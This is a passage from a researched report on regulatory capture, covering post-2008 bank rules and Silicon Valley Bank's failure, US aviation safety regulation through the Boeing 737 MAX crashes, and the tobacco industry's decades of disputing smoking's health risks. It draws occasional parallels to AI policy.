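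The agencies finished the Volcker rule in December 2013, more than two years late. It was stricter than their proposal in one respect, requiring banks to tie each hedge to specific risks. JPMorgan Chase had lost about $6 billion in 2012 on trades that it described as hedging. Regulators simplified and loosened the rule in 2019 and 2020.

Other rules were late too. By June 2013 agencies had written only 38 per cent of the 398 rules that Dodd-Frank required and had missed about three-fifths of the deadlines that had come due, according to *Why Lobbyists Win* (2013), from the progressive news site Common Dreams. Lobbyists, whom the site blames, contributed to the delay, but so did the number of rules and the need for several agencies to agree on the same text.

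### *Business Roundtable v. SEC*

Dodd-Frank also authorised the SEC to give shareholders more power over who sits on a company's board. In August 2010 the SEC adopted a rule requiring a company to include, in the voting materials it sent to all shareholders, candidates nominated by investors who had held at least 3 per cent of its voting shares for three years. Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives, and the US Chamber of Commerce sued the SEC.

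The federal appeals court in Washington struck down the rule in July 2011. The law requires the SEC to consider how its rules affect efficiency, competition and the raising of capital. Judge Douglas Ginsburg wrote that the agency had "inconsistently and opportunistically framed" the costs and benefits. For example, it had not estimated what companies would spend to oppose shareholders' candidates, although commenters had supplied figures from earlier contests.

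The SEC had badly underestimated the cost of section 404 a few years earlier, so there was some reason to demand better numbers. But the benefits of a new rule are often harder to measure in advance than its costs, because companies can estimate what they will spend on lawyers but nobody yet has data on how boards will behave under the rule.

Bo Becker, Daniel Bergstresser and Guhan Subramanian later tested this rule by studying how share prices moved when the SEC unexpectedly suspended it in October 2010 to wait for the court. Shares in the companies most exposed to the rule fell relative to others, which suggests that investors expected it to do more good than harm, though a few days of share prices are limited evidence. The SEC did not appeal, and it put much more work into economic analysis afterwards. Shareholders then pressed companies one at a time, and most of the largest companies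 voluntarily adopted similar rules.

### Silicon Valley Bank

Dodd-Frank set stricter standards for banks with at least $50 billion in assets. Mid-sized banks said these standards made sense only for much larger banks. In 2015 Greg Becker, the chief executive of Silicon Valley Bank, asked a Senate committee to raise the threshold and said his bank's business carried little risk. Congress raised the threshold to $250 billion in 2018, with votes from both parties, and let the Federal Reserve decide which standards to keep for banks with $100 billion to $250 billion. In 2019 the Federal Reserve relaxed many of them.

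Silicon Valley Bank roughly tripled in size between 2019 and 2021. It put much of its depositors' money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose. ANI's *Fed review finds supervisory delays contributed to Silicon Valley Bank failure* reports that 94 per cent of its deposits were uninsured. On 8 March 2023 the bank announced a $1.8 billion loss from selling securities. Customers withdrew more than $40 billion the next day, and the bank expected them to withdraw another $100 billion. Regulators closed it on 10 March.

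The Federal Reserve (2023) published its own review seven weeks later, under Michael Barr, its vice chair for supervision. The review blamed SVB's directors and managers first. It found that the Fed's supervisors had underestimated the bank's problems and had been too slow to make it fix the ones they identified. It also blamed the 2019 changes and a shift in supervisory policy for weakening supervision. The review conceded that stricter rules "may not have prevented the firm's failure", as quoted in Regulatory Report's *Bank's board, EGRRCPA, supervision lapses played key roles in failure of SVB* (2023), but said they would probably have made the bank more resilient.

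Critics of this account think SVB's interest-rate risk and poor management mattered more than the relaxed rules, and they have some good evidence. Most of SVB's losses were on bonds it planned to hold until they matured, and neither the old rules nor the new ones deducted such losses from capital. The Federal Reserve's 2022 stress test, which estimates how banks would cope in a crisis, assumed interest rates would fall. However, the Federal Reserve estimated that in December 2022 SVB held about 9 per cent less in easily sold assets than the older rules would have required. Under those rules, the shortfall might have forced SVB to act earlier.

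A second review, by the Federal Reserve's inspector general, did not settle the argument. In *Silicon Valley Bank failure* (2023), the law firm Davis Polk interpreted it as criticism of the relaxed rules only for the period when SVB had between $50 billion and $100 billion in assets. The firm also called Barr's review a self-assessment written under extreme time pressure. But a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee cites both reviews as evidence against the 2019 changes.

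Michelle Bowman, who succeeded Barr as vice chair for supervision, hired the consulting firm Starling to conduct a new review of Silicon Valley Bank's collapse. In March 2026, when the review had only just begun, she was already calling the collapse "a failure of supervision and a failure of bank management" (Schroeder, 2026, *Fed's Bowman says new external review of Silicon Valley Bank failure underway*). In September she announced Starling's first findings, which were that supervisors knew or should have known about the main weaknesses by March 2022, that some staff thought it safer not to act unless they were certain, and that the 2018 changes had not caused the delay. Senator Elizabeth Warren said the review appeared to "rewrite history", and had earlier pointed to Starling's links with Randal Quarles, who had overseen the 2019 changes (NBC Palm Springs, 2026, *Federal Reserve Review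 Finds Supervisors Missed Warning Signs Before SVB Collapse*).

Bowman did not publish the full report with these findings. *SVB report explores existing record, leaves new insights for later* (Campbell, 2026) describes the first instalment as an assessment of three earlier government reviews, so the instalment adds little new evidence. Slow supervision and weaker rules could both have contributed to SVB's failure, so evidence of slow supervision does not rule out the 2019 changes as a cause.

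### The Basel III endgame

Bank capital is money from shareholders and past profits, which a bank does not have to repay. It absorbs losses before depositors or taxpayers do. A bank can lend this money, although people often describe it as cash in reserve. Banks often prefer to borrow more and use less capital, partly because interest on debt reduces their taxes and partly because lenders expect the government to rescue a large bank.

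In July 2023 regulators proposed to carry out the last of the international capital standards agreed after the 2008 crisis, known as the Basel III endgame. The proposal applied to banks with at least $100 billion in assets. It would have raised their capital requirements by 16 per cent overall, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* (2026), and by up to 20 per cent for some banks.

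The MortgagePoint's *Banking Regulators Release Reform Package to Overhaul Capital Requirements* (2026) calls the banks' response "an extraordinary opposition campaign". The Bank Policy Institute, a trade group, ran television advertisements, some during football games, warning that the rule would make borrowing more expensive for families and small businesses. Civil rights groups objected that the rule's treatment of mortgages with small down payments could hurt Black and Hispanic buyers. The institute also prepared to sue and hired Eugene Scalia, who had argued *Business Roundtable* for the challengers.

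The industry argued on economic grounds that higher requirements make lending more expensive and push it to companies that regulators watch less closely. Mondaq's *Loosening the Reins* accepts that the reforms after 2008 made banks more resilient, but says they also discouraged traditional lending and let nonbank firms take a growing share of it.

Higher capital requirements would probably raise borrowing costs slightly. In 2010 the Basel Committee, the group of regulators that writes international banking standards, estimated that each extra percentage point of capital adds about 0.13 points to the interest rate on loans. By that estimate, a bank whose requirement rose by 16 per cent, from 10 to 11.6 per cent of its risk-weighted assets, would charge about 0.2 points more, or $20 a year on a $10,000 loan. Some borrowers would face larger increases because the proposal raised requirements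 more for some loans than for others. Regulators have to weigh this cost against the chance of preventing another crisis, which is much harder to estimate.

Asharq Al-Awsat, an Arabic-language newspaper, reported in October 2026 that banks had persuaded Republicans and dozens of Democrats in Congress to press the Federal Reserve for changes to its proposed capital rules. The Federal Reserve's board was also divided. In September 2024 Michael Barr, its vice chair for supervision, outlined a version that would have raised capital requirements for the largest banks by 9 per cent, but regulators never formally issued it. After President Trump returned to office in 2025, Barr gave up the vice chair post to avoid a legal fight over it, though he stayed on the board.

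Bowman's version, which regulators proposed in March 2026, would cut capital requirements by 4.8 per cent for the largest banks and 7.8 per cent for smaller ones, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Regulators release proposals to ease bank capital requirements* (2026). The Federal Reserve's board voted 6–1 to seek comment on it, with Barr opposed. The new approach would be compulsory only for banks with more than $700 billion in assets, according to Simpson Thacher's *Basel III Endgame Evolution* (2026). But one change, which responds to SVB's failure, would require some large banks to count unrealised gains and losses on certain securities in their capital.

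In three years, the plan for the largest banks' capital requirements went from a large increase to a small cut. The banks openly sought this change, and their campaign helped delay the rule until officials who agreed with them took office. To count as capture under Carpenter and Moss's test, the change must also harm the public, and regulators disagree about whether large banks already had enough capital.

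Asharq Al-Awsat reported that most bank executives now preferred a quick vote with Democratic appointees' support over further cuts, because a later administration would find a rule passed that way harder to reverse. Some banks still wanted further cuts. Portfolio's *Lazít a Fed* (2026), a Hungarian news report, describes their objection to holding capital against unused credit lines they can cancel at any time. Regulators reply that banks might not cancel them in a crisis.

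Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, has sued Bowman and the Federal Reserve, accusing her of meeting secretly with the heads of large banks to manipulate the proposal. In November the Federal Reserve asked the judge to dismiss the case as premature because the rules were not final (Perera, 2026, *Fed Says Better Markets' Capital Rule Bias Suit Is Premature*). On 1 December 2026 Bowman told Congress that she expected the board to vote on the final rules by the end of the year (Schroeder, 2026, *Bowman*).

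## Aviation: from requested regulation to the Boeing 737 MAX

Meatpackers, drug makers and banks fought many of the laws that governed them, but in the 1920s American aviation companies asked Congress for regulation. Flying later became one of the safest ways to travel. Even so, engineers twice noticed dangers that manufacturers left unfixed in aircraft already carrying passengers. A DC-10 crash near Paris killed 346 people in 1974, and two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX killed the same number in 2018 and 2019.

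### Why the industry wanted a law

In the early 1920s federal law let anyone build a plane and sell rides in it. Downs's *Calvin Coolidge, Dwight Morrow, and the Air Commerce Act of 1926* reports that the new airlines had inadequate aircraft, no liability insurance, almost no airports and a sceptical public. Federal certificates for planes and pilots could reassure passengers and insurers, much as the government's stamp on exported meat had been meant to reassure foreign buyers after 1891. Airlines also had more to fear from accidents than the meatpackers did. Few people who fell ill from bad meat could tell which company had produced it, but newspapers reported serious crashes, and one airline's crash could frighten passengers away from all of them.

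Herbert Hoover, the secretary of commerce, called aviation "the only industry that favors it be regulated by the government". Downs considers this not quite accurate, because manufacturers distrusted one another and the industry's lobbyists often disagreed. But the main objections in Congress came from members who wanted to protect the states' powers, feared the cost of building airports, or thought landowners owned the air above their property.

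The Air Commerce Act of May 1926 required the Department of Commerce to license pilots, certify aircraft, mark air routes, investigate accidents and "foster" air commerce. William MacCracken, a Chicago lawyer who had founded an aviation association, wrote much of the act and then ran the Aeronautics Branch that enforced it. He left in 1929, and the next year he chaired meetings with the large airlines about who would get the government's airmail routes. Senator Hugo Black, who later exposed the utilities' fake telegrams, investigated the airmail contracts, and Congress held MacCracken in contempt for refusing to testify, according to *William P. MacCracken, Jr.*, a biography from today's regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA).

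The 1926 Act fits Stigler's picture of an industry that acquires regulation for its own benefit better than the food and drug laws do. But the Act also benefited passengers, and the industry soon objected to the provision that would have let them learn why planes crashed.

### Secrecy about crashes

The Act required the department to "make public the causes of accidents". MacCracken at first published detailed reports, but pilots, manufacturers and airlines protested, and he switched to publishing statistics twice a year. *The "Rock"* (Johnson, 2000) traces how this policy ended.

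Clarence Young, MacCracken's successor, argued that witnesses spoke more freely in private and that published reports would help "ambulance-chasing" lawyers. To illustrate the first point, Senator Hiram Bingham described a fatal crash that investigators could not explain until a friend of the dead pilot told them in confidence that the two men had been drunk and were still not quite sober at take-off. But the secretary of commerce admitted to a Senate committee that airlines received the department's findings, and a senator asked why the families of the dead did not.

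In January 1930, airline employees destroyed the wreckage of a crashed plane as soon as the bodies could be moved, and threatened photographers at the site. An inspector from the Department of Commerce had given them permission. "We are trying to sell aviation to the public," he said, adding that wreckage had "a bad effect". The 1926 Act had directed his department to promote aviation as well as regulate it.

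On 31 March 1931, a crash in Kansas killed eight people, including Knute Rockne, the football coach at Notre Dame and one of the most famous men in the country. A crash in California the year before had killed twice as many people without changing the Department of Commerce's policy. Within days of Rockne's death, the department announced that a propeller had broken. It then found the propeller buried beneath the engine and blamed ice instead. In May it grounded similar planes because of doubts about their wooden wings.

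Congress settled the dispute in 1934 with a compromise. Investigators could subpoena witnesses and publish what they found, but nobody could use their findings as evidence in a lawsuit. A similar rule still applies, so families who sue an airline or manufacturer cannot show the jury the official conclusion about the cause of a crash.

### The Grand Canyon collision

On 30 June 1956 a TWA Constellation and a United DC-7 collided over the Grand Canyon, killing all 128 people aboard. Both were in airspace where controllers did not keep aircraft apart, so pilots had to see and avoid each other. Radar covered little of the country, and military aircraft flew under separate control.

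Congress provided more money for radar and controllers, but it did not create a stronger agency until two collisions between airliners and military jets killed another 61 people in April and May 1958. The Federal Aviation Act, passed that August, set up the independent forerunner of today's FAA, with authority to write safety rules and control both civilian and military use of the airspace. The airlines had little reason to resist, because the law took power mainly from the armed forces and other agencies, and it gave the airlines safer routes.

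### Learning from crashes and near misses

The FAA's own rules or controllers may contribute to a crash, so a separate body, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), determines the cause. Congress created the NTSB in 1967 and made it fully independent in 1975. The board asks the manufacturer, the airline and the unions to help collect evidence because they know the aircraft, but it excludes them from the analysis. It cannot order changes, but it publishes its recommendations, and the FAA must answer them in writing.

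Accident investigations usually begin after people have died. In December 1974 a TWA jet descended too early on its approach to Dulles Airport near Washington and hit a mountain, killing 92 people. Six weeks earlier, a United crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA's pilots.

The FAA started a reporting programme in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 NASA took over collecting the reports. It removes names before sharing the reports. If a pilot reports an unintentional violation within ten days, the FAA generally waives the penalty, with exceptions for crimes, accidents and recent offenders. Pilots accepted the programme because reporting a mistake protected them if someone else had noticed it.

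Airlines had a different reason to cooperate, because a rival's crash could drive away their customers too. In 1997 companies, unions and government agencies formed the Commercial Aviation Safety Team, which decided that airlines would share safety data and not compete on safety. Its analysts study anonymous reports and recordings from ordinary flights. They can notice, for example, that planes are approaching a runway too fast before one crashes there. Higgins's *Flying Is Safe Thanks to Data and Cooperation* proposes a similar body for AI companies.

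Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra of MIT estimated in 2024 that one airline passenger died for every 350,000 boardings worldwide between 1968 and 1977, compared with one for every 13.7 million between 2018 and 2022. Higgins puts the risk on American airlines at less than 1 in 98 million. Better engines, navigation and cockpit warnings explain much of the improvement, so it is hard to say how much sharing reports contributed.

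A weakness in this system became clear on 29 January 2025, when an army helicopter flew into an American Airlines regional jet near Reagan Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. The NTSB found that FAA data already showed 85 dangerously close encounters between helicopters and airliners there since late 2021. That data was enough to warn the FAA of the danger, but the agency had not moved the helicopter route.

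### The DC-10 cargo door

On 12 June 1972 the rear cargo door of an American Airlines DC-10 blew off over Windsor, Ontario. Air rushed out of the hold, and the higher pressure in the cabin above pushed part of the floor down onto the plane's control cables. The crew landed in Detroit and all 67 people aboard survived. The door's design had allowed a baggage handler to force the handle shut when the latches were not fully closed, which made the door look locked.

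FAA engineers drafted an airworthiness directive, which would have required airlines to fix the door. But on 15 June the head of the FAA, John Shaffer, called Jackson McGowen, who ran the Douglas division of the manufacturer, McDonnell Douglas. They agreed that the company would instead send airlines service bulletins, which only recommend changes. This spared McDonnell Douglas the publicity of a directive while it was competing with Lockheed for orders. In July the NTSB recommended a safer lock and vents in the cabin floor, so that losing a door would not make the floor collapse. The FAA did not require the vents.

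Meanwhile Dan Applegate, an engineer at Convair, the subcontractor that built the DC-10's fuselage and doors, wrote to his managers that more cargo doors would inevitably come open and that this would usually destroy the plane. Convair did not pass the warning to McDonnell Douglas, partly because it feared having to pay for the changes.

On 3 March 1974 a Turkish Airlines DC-10 lost its rear cargo door soon after leaving Paris. The floor collapsed, the pilots lost control, and everyone aboard died. According to McDonnell Douglas's records, its workers had strengthened the door's lock before delivery, but they had not.

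The FAA then made the door changes mandatory, and in 1975 it required better floor protection on all large jets. Applegate's memo became public through the families' lawsuits. A directive in 1972 might not have saved the Turkish plane, because the false factory record could have misled an inspector too. The vents would probably have saved it even with a badly locked door.

### How Boeing employees certify Boeing aircraft

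The FAA does not have enough engineers to check every part of a new airliner, so it authorises some of the manufacturers' employees to do much of the checking. Under a 2005 rule, a manufacturer can choose and manage these people. Boeing calls them authorised representatives. They remain on Boeing's payroll but act for the FAA when they decide whether a design meets FAA rules. Around the time of the MAX crashes, about 45 FAA staff supervised some 1,500 of them.

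Supporters of delegated certification argue that the people who design an aircraft understand it best. In 2019 the FAA's acting head, Daniel Elwell, told senators that doing all the work in-house would take about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion. Manufacturers' employees also did much of the certification work during the decades when deaths fell steeply. A committee that the Department of Transportation set up after the crashes concluded in January 2020 that the system was effective, though it recommended improvements.

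The objection to delegation is that a representative who finds a problem may delay a project on which colleagues' jobs depend. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) cites Boeing's 2016 survey, in which 39 per cent of the representatives who answered had perceived "undue pressure". In a later FAA survey, 43 per cent of the employees who answered thought the agency delegated too much.

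Manufacturers wanted the FAA to delegate more work, and they lobbied for a law that made it harder for the agency to take back work it had already delegated. The law was signed on 5 October 2018, 24 days before the first crash of a 737 MAX.

### MCAS and the price of pilot training

Boeing designed the MAX, the fourth generation of its 737, to compete with a new Airbus. The MAX's engines were larger than on earlier 737s and sat in a different position, which made the plane less stable in some conditions. Boeing compensated with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). If a sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the airflow, MCAS moved the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. The plane had two of these sensors, but MCAS relied on one at a time. If that sensor was faulty, MCAS could push the nose down when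 the plane was flying normally, and do it again after the pilots corrected it.

Airlines wanted pilots of older 737s to be able to switch to the MAX without expensive simulator training. Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million per plane if the FAA required that training. Southwest had ordered 200 planes and had an option to buy 191 more, so the requirement could have cost Boeing between $200 million and nearly $400 million.

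In June 2013 Boeing employees agreed to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system. According to their minutes, if they emphasised that it was new, "there may be a greater certification and training impact". One of Boeing's authorised representatives agreed with the plan.

Boeing also had evidence that pilots might not react in time. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and called the result "catastrophic". FAA guidance assumes pilots will respond within four seconds. At least four authorised representatives knew of the test, but the House committee found no evidence that anyone told the FAA. Boeing said the rules did not require it to report the result.

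In March 2016 Boeing gave MCAS more power to move the stabilizer at low speeds. Within hours it asked the FAA to let it remove references to MCAS from the pilots' manual, and the FAA agreed. The officials who approved the removal did not know about the redesign until after the first crash. The committee could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the redesign and the request. Michael Teal, the chief project engineer, had approved the redesign but said he had not known that MCAS relied on a single sensor or could activate repeatedly. Some of the information the FAA lacked at that point had therefore not reached Boeing's senior managers either.

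The planes also had a cockpit alert to tell pilots when the two sensors disagreed, but it did not work on more than 80 per cent of them. Boeing discovered this in August 2017 and planned to fix it in 2020, but did not tell airlines until after the first crash.

### The crashes and who was to blame

On 29 October 2018 a faulty sensor triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta. The software pushed the nose down more than 20 times before the plane hit the sea, killing 189 people. A different crew had survived the same fault in the same plane a day earlier because an off-duty pilot in the cockpit told them to cut the power to the stabilizer. In December the FAA estimated that without a fix the MAX might have about 15 fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. It let the planes keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software. On 10 March 2019 another faulty reading brought down an Ethiopian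 Airlines flight, killing 157 people. China, the European Union and Canada grounded the MAX before the FAA did on 13 March.

Boeing said it had expected pilots to treat the fault as a runaway stabilizer, an emergency they already trained for. Its chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, admitted to Congress in October 2019 that the company had made mistakes. Some writers put more of the blame on the airlines. Lion Air had a poor safety record, and the captain who flew the plane the day before the crash had not reported how his crew stopped the fault. But Boeing's own test pilot had been too slow to stop it in a simulator, and Boeing had removed MCAS from the airline pilots' manual.

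Democratic staff wrote the House report, and Republicans on the committee called it "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. But much of the report's evidence comes from Boeing's own emails and documents, and in 2021 Boeing admitted to prosecutors that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS.

The House committee called the FAA's conduct regulatory capture. Its best evidence is that FAA managers had sided with Boeing against the agency's own engineers, including over lightning protection on another aircraft, the 787. In Carpenter and Moss's terms, this would be weak capture, because the public is much safer with the FAA than without it.

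It is less clear that delegation caused the crashes. Boeing's representatives kept quiet about what they knew, but the FAA's own staff decided how much training pilots needed and agreed to the change in the manual. They made these decisions badly because Boeing had withheld information. Returning the delegated work to the FAA would not have solved that problem unless Boeing also had to disclose more.

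### The law of 2020

Congress kept delegation but changed its terms. The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020 requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about safety-critical systems, including software that can move the controls without a pilot's command. The FAA must approve each new representative, and managers who interfere with representatives can face penalties. The Act also repealed parts of the 2018 law.

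One of its provisions gave manufacturers two years to finish certifying any new airliner that lacked a modern crew-alerting system, which helps pilots prioritize warnings. The 737 was Boeing's only airliner without one, and two new versions of the MAX were going to miss the deadline. Boeing argued that pilots would be safer if all MAX cockpits worked alike. In December 2022 Congress exempted both versions in return for other safety improvements.

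### The criminal case

In January 2021 the Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the FAA. The department agreed to drop the charge after three years if Boeing paid $2.5 billion, mostly in compensation to airlines, and complied with anti-fraud laws. The only person to stand trial was Mark Forkner, the former chief technical pilot, who had dealt with the FAA on training. His lawyers argued that Boeing's engineers had not told him about the changes to MCAS, and a jury acquitted him in 2022.

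On 5 January 2024, two days before the agreement was due to expire, a door plug (a panel that fills an unused exit) blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 in flight. Nobody died. The NTSB found that Boeing's workers had removed the plug in the factory to repair rivets, kept no record of removing it, and put it back without its four bolts. The board also criticised the FAA for failing to make Boeing correct repeated problems of this kind. The FAA limited production of the MAX to 38 planes a month.

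That May, the Justice Department decided that Boeing had broken the 2021 agreement. Boeing agreed to plead guilty, but Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the deal in December, partly because of how it would have chosen an outside monitor. In May 2025, under the Trump administration, prosecutors stopped demanding a guilty plea. Reuters' *Appeals Court Upholds Dismissal of Boeing Criminal Case* (2026) sets out the new terms. Boeing would pay the victims' families $444.5 million (about $1.3 million for each person killed), pay a $243.6 million fine, and spend $455 million on its safety, quality and compliance programmes. It could hire a compliance consultant instead of an independent monitor.

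Prosecutors argued that a jury might acquit Boeing, a reasonable fear after Forkner's trial. Boeing's lawyer said more than 60 families supported the deal, according to WTOP News' *US appeals court denies bid from families of Boeing 737 Max crash* (2026). O'Connor dismissed the case in November 2025 because he thought he had no power to refuse, but wrote that the deal "fails to secure the necessary accountability to ensure the safety of the flying public".

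An appeals court upheld the dismissal on 31 March 2026. In *A Fifth Circuit Bait-and-Switch to Ignore Crime Victims' Rights* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026), the families' lawyer complained that the same court had called their challenge premature in 2023 and now called it too late. In May the court refused to rehear the case (Curley, 2026, *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case*).

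Private lawsuits have had mixed results. Shareholders who accused Boeing's directors of neglecting safety before the MAX crashes won a $237.5 million settlement in 2021. In 2026, a Delaware judge dismissed a similar suit over the door plug, according to Law360's *Boeing Beats Suit Over Board's 737 Max Safety Oversight*. In 2021, Boeing accepted liability for the Ethiopian crash, so juries in those cases decide only how much it must pay. Law360's *Boeing, UN Worker's Family Set For 3rd Ethiopian Air Trial* describes preparations for the third such trial.

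### The return of some powers to Boeing

In September 2025 the FAA proposed to fine Boeing $3.1 million, less than a tenth of what airlines pay for a single MAX. The violations it cited included some connected with the door plug and interference with safety officials' independence.

The same month, the FAA let Boeing resume issuing some airworthiness certificates for the 737 MAX and 787. Each new plane needs a certificate before an airline can fly it, confirming that the finished aircraft matches the approved design and is safe to operate. The FAA had stopped Boeing from issuing them for the MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. From 29 September 2025, Boeing and the FAA issued them in alternate weeks. The FAA said this would give its inspectors more time to watch production, where the door-plug failure had begun. In October it raised the limit on MAX production to 42 planes a month.

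## Tobacco: disputing the science, and disclosure through lawsuits

Cigarettes had killed millions of Americans by 2009, when a federal agency first gained general authority over them. Tobacco companies had held off regulators for decades by disputing that smoking caused disease. Disputing this became much harder in the 1990s, when lawsuits forced the companies to hand over their own research and correspondence. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) is among the works that apply this history to AI.

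### The Plaza Hotel meeting and the Frank Statement

In 1950 British and American researchers reported that lung cancer patients were much more likely than other patients to be smokers. Three years later an American team found that painting cigarette tar on the backs of mice gave many of them tumours.

On 15 December 1953 the heads of most large American cigarette companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York. Paul Hahn of the American Tobacco Company had called the meeting, according to Tobacco Tactics' *Tobacco Industry Research Committee*. Liggett & Myers stayed out because it preferred to ignore the controversy, according to minutes in SourceWatch's *Tobacco industry public relations strategies*. The others hired John Hill, the head of the public relations firm Hill & Knowlton. Tobacco Tactics' *Hill & Knowlton* reports that he told the companies a flat denial would look self-interested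 and advised them to demand more research instead.

On 4 January 1954, tobacco companies ran a full-page advertisement in more than 400 newspapers. *A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers* (1954) said that there was "no proof that cigarette smoking is one of the causes" of lung cancer, and that the statistics could equally implicate many other aspects of modern life. The companies accepted their customers' health as a responsibility "paramount to every other consideration in our business" and promised to cooperate with public health officials. They also set up the Tobacco Industry Research Committee, later the Council for Tobacco Research, with an advisory board of independent scientists.

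Hill & Knowlton ran the committee. *Sugar Industry Influence on the Scientific Agenda* recounts that the committee's associate scientific director, Robert Hockett, had done similar work for the sugar industry. The committee paid for real research at universities, but much of it dealt with the basic biology of cancer and could not show whether smoking caused it. The companies could still cite the spending as a sign that the question was open.

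Some doubt was reasonable in 1954. The statistician Ronald Fisher later suggested that a gene might make people both more inclined to smoke and more prone to cancer. Jerome Cornfield and colleagues replied in 1959 that smokers got lung cancer about nine times as often as non-smokers, so a gene that explained the whole difference would have to be at least nine times as common among smokers. Nobody had found such a gene. By then health officials in Britain and the United States had accepted that smoking caused lung cancer, but the companies disputed it for almost forty more years.

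### What the companies knew

In February 1953, ten months before the Plaza meeting, Claude Teague, a chemist at R. J. Reynolds, reviewed the published studies for the company and concluded that they tended to confirm a link between heavy smoking and lung cancer. In 1958, three scientists from British tobacco companies toured American laboratories and reported that all but one of the people they met believed smoking caused lung cancer. Addison Yeaman, Brown & Williamson's chief lawyer, wrote in 1963 that nicotine was addictive and that the company was in the business of selling it.

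Brown & Williamson wrote in a 1969 memo that "Doubt is our product". ColdType's *Issue 139* (2017) quotes the head of research at British American Tobacco, who conceded in 1976 that demanding scientific proof was "always a formula for inaction and delay".

The companies' opponents picked these lines out of millions of pages, and the lines do not show what every executive believed in every year. Still, research chiefs and lawyers at several companies had privately reached conclusions that their employers publicly denied.

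### The labelling law of 1965

In January 1964 the surgeon general, Luther Terry, released a report in which ten experts found that smoking was "causally related to lung cancer in men". The Center for the Study of Tobacco and Society's *Blowing Smoke* describes the crowded press conference. The Federal Trade Commission soon adopted a rule requiring packs and advertisements to warn that smoking was dangerous and could cause death from cancer.

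The companies took the matter to Congress, where members from tobacco-growing states held powerful positions. The Federal Cigarette Labeling and Advertising Act of 1965 replaced the commission's warning with a milder one that did not mention cancer or death: "Caution: Cigarette Smoking May Be Hazardous to Your Health." The Act also stopped the commission from requiring warnings in advertisements until 1969. It preempted state and local labels through a clause, quoted by Judge Don Willett (2026) in *R J Reynolds Tobacco Company v. Food & Drug Administration*, that barred anyone from requiring any other "statement relating to smoking and health" on a pack. A single national label was a reasonable request, much like AI companies' current request for a single national AI law, but the label could have carried a stronger warning.

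Congress strengthened the wording of the cigarette warning label in 1970 and banned cigarette advertising on television and radio from the following January. It also preempted state health rules on cigarette advertising. The companies did not fight the broadcasting ban very hard, partly because it would also end most of the free anti-smoking messages that stations had been carrying to balance the advertisements.

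The labels also helped the companies in court. If a smoker sued, the companies could argue that every pack had carried a warning, even while their spokesmen denied that anyone had proved the danger. Rose Cipollone, a New Jersey smoker, sued in 1983 and died of lung cancer the next year. In 1988 a jury awarded her husband $400,000, the first damages verdict against a cigarette company in a smoking lawsuit. The Supreme Court ruled in 1992 that federal law blocked claims that the companies should have put stronger warnings in their advertising after 1969, but it left room for claims of fraud. Her family then dropped the case because it had become too expensive.

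Smokers and their families filed about 800 claims against tobacco companies between 1954 and 1994 and collected nothing. A lawyer for R. J. Reynolds wrote in 1988 that the companies won by making the other side spend all its money. But because fraud claims were still possible, evidence of what the companies had privately known became very valuable.

### Leaked documents and Jeffrey Wigand

In April 1994 the heads of seven tobacco companies told a House subcommittee under oath that they did not believe nicotine was addictive. A few weeks later Stanton Glantz, a professor at the University of California, San Francisco, received about 4,000 pages of Brown & Williamson's papers from an anonymous sender. Merrell Williams, a paralegal whose firm was sorting the company's files, had secretly copied them. Brown & Williamson sued to get the papers back, but the courts refused, and in 1995 the university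 put them online.

*Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress* reports that those papers changed how health officials dealt with the industry. It also cites a 1989 plan, written for a British tobacco company, which showed that companies knew voluntary marketing codes did not work but promoted them to avoid binding rules.

Jeffrey Wigand was Brown & Williamson's head of research until the company fired him in 1993. He had signed an agreement not to discuss its business. In 1995 he gave an interview to the CBS programme *60 Minutes*, but CBS held it back because its lawyers feared a lawsuit for inducing him to break the agreement. In November he testified in a case brought by the state of Mississippi. He said the chief executive had lied to Congress about nicotine, and that company lawyers had edited damaging material out of scientific records. CBS broadcast the interview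 the following February, after the Wall Street Journal had published his testimony.

The company gave reporters a 500-page dossier on Wigand's character, but the Journal found that the evidence for many of its accusations was weak or contradictory. A jury might still have doubted a dismissed employee, but the leaked papers supported much of what he said.

### The state lawsuits and the Minnesota files

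Mississippi was the first state to sue, in May 1994. It wanted the companies to repay what it had spent on treating poor patients with smoking-related diseases. The companies could not use the defence that the plaintiff had chosen to smoke. Private lawyers paid many of the costs of suing in return for a share of any winnings. The companies had a serious argument that smokers offset their medical costs by paying cigarette taxes and, because many die early, by collecting less in pensions and nursing care. The economist Kip Viscusi supported this argument with estimates. No jury decided whether it was a good defence, because the cases ended in settlements.

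In 1997 the companies and most of the states agreed on a national deal worth $368.5 billion. The companies would have accepted FDA regulation in exchange for limits on future lawsuits. The deal needed an act of Congress. When senators made the terms harsher, the companies spent about $40 million on advertisements attacking the bill as a tax increase, and it failed in June 1998.

Minnesota had meanwhile concentrated on discovery. The companies produced about 35 million pages, far too many for the state's lawyers to read, so the judge ordered them to hand over their internal indexes, which showed the state where to look. He also found that they had misused the confidentiality of legal advice to hide research, and ordered the release of about 39,000 more documents. The companies settled in May 1998, just before the jury began to deliberate. They agreed to pay more than $6 billion and to keep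 the files open to the public. Researchers can now search the files online, and *Applying a Commercial Determinants of Health Lens* identifies the host as the university library in San Francisco.

### The settlement of 1998

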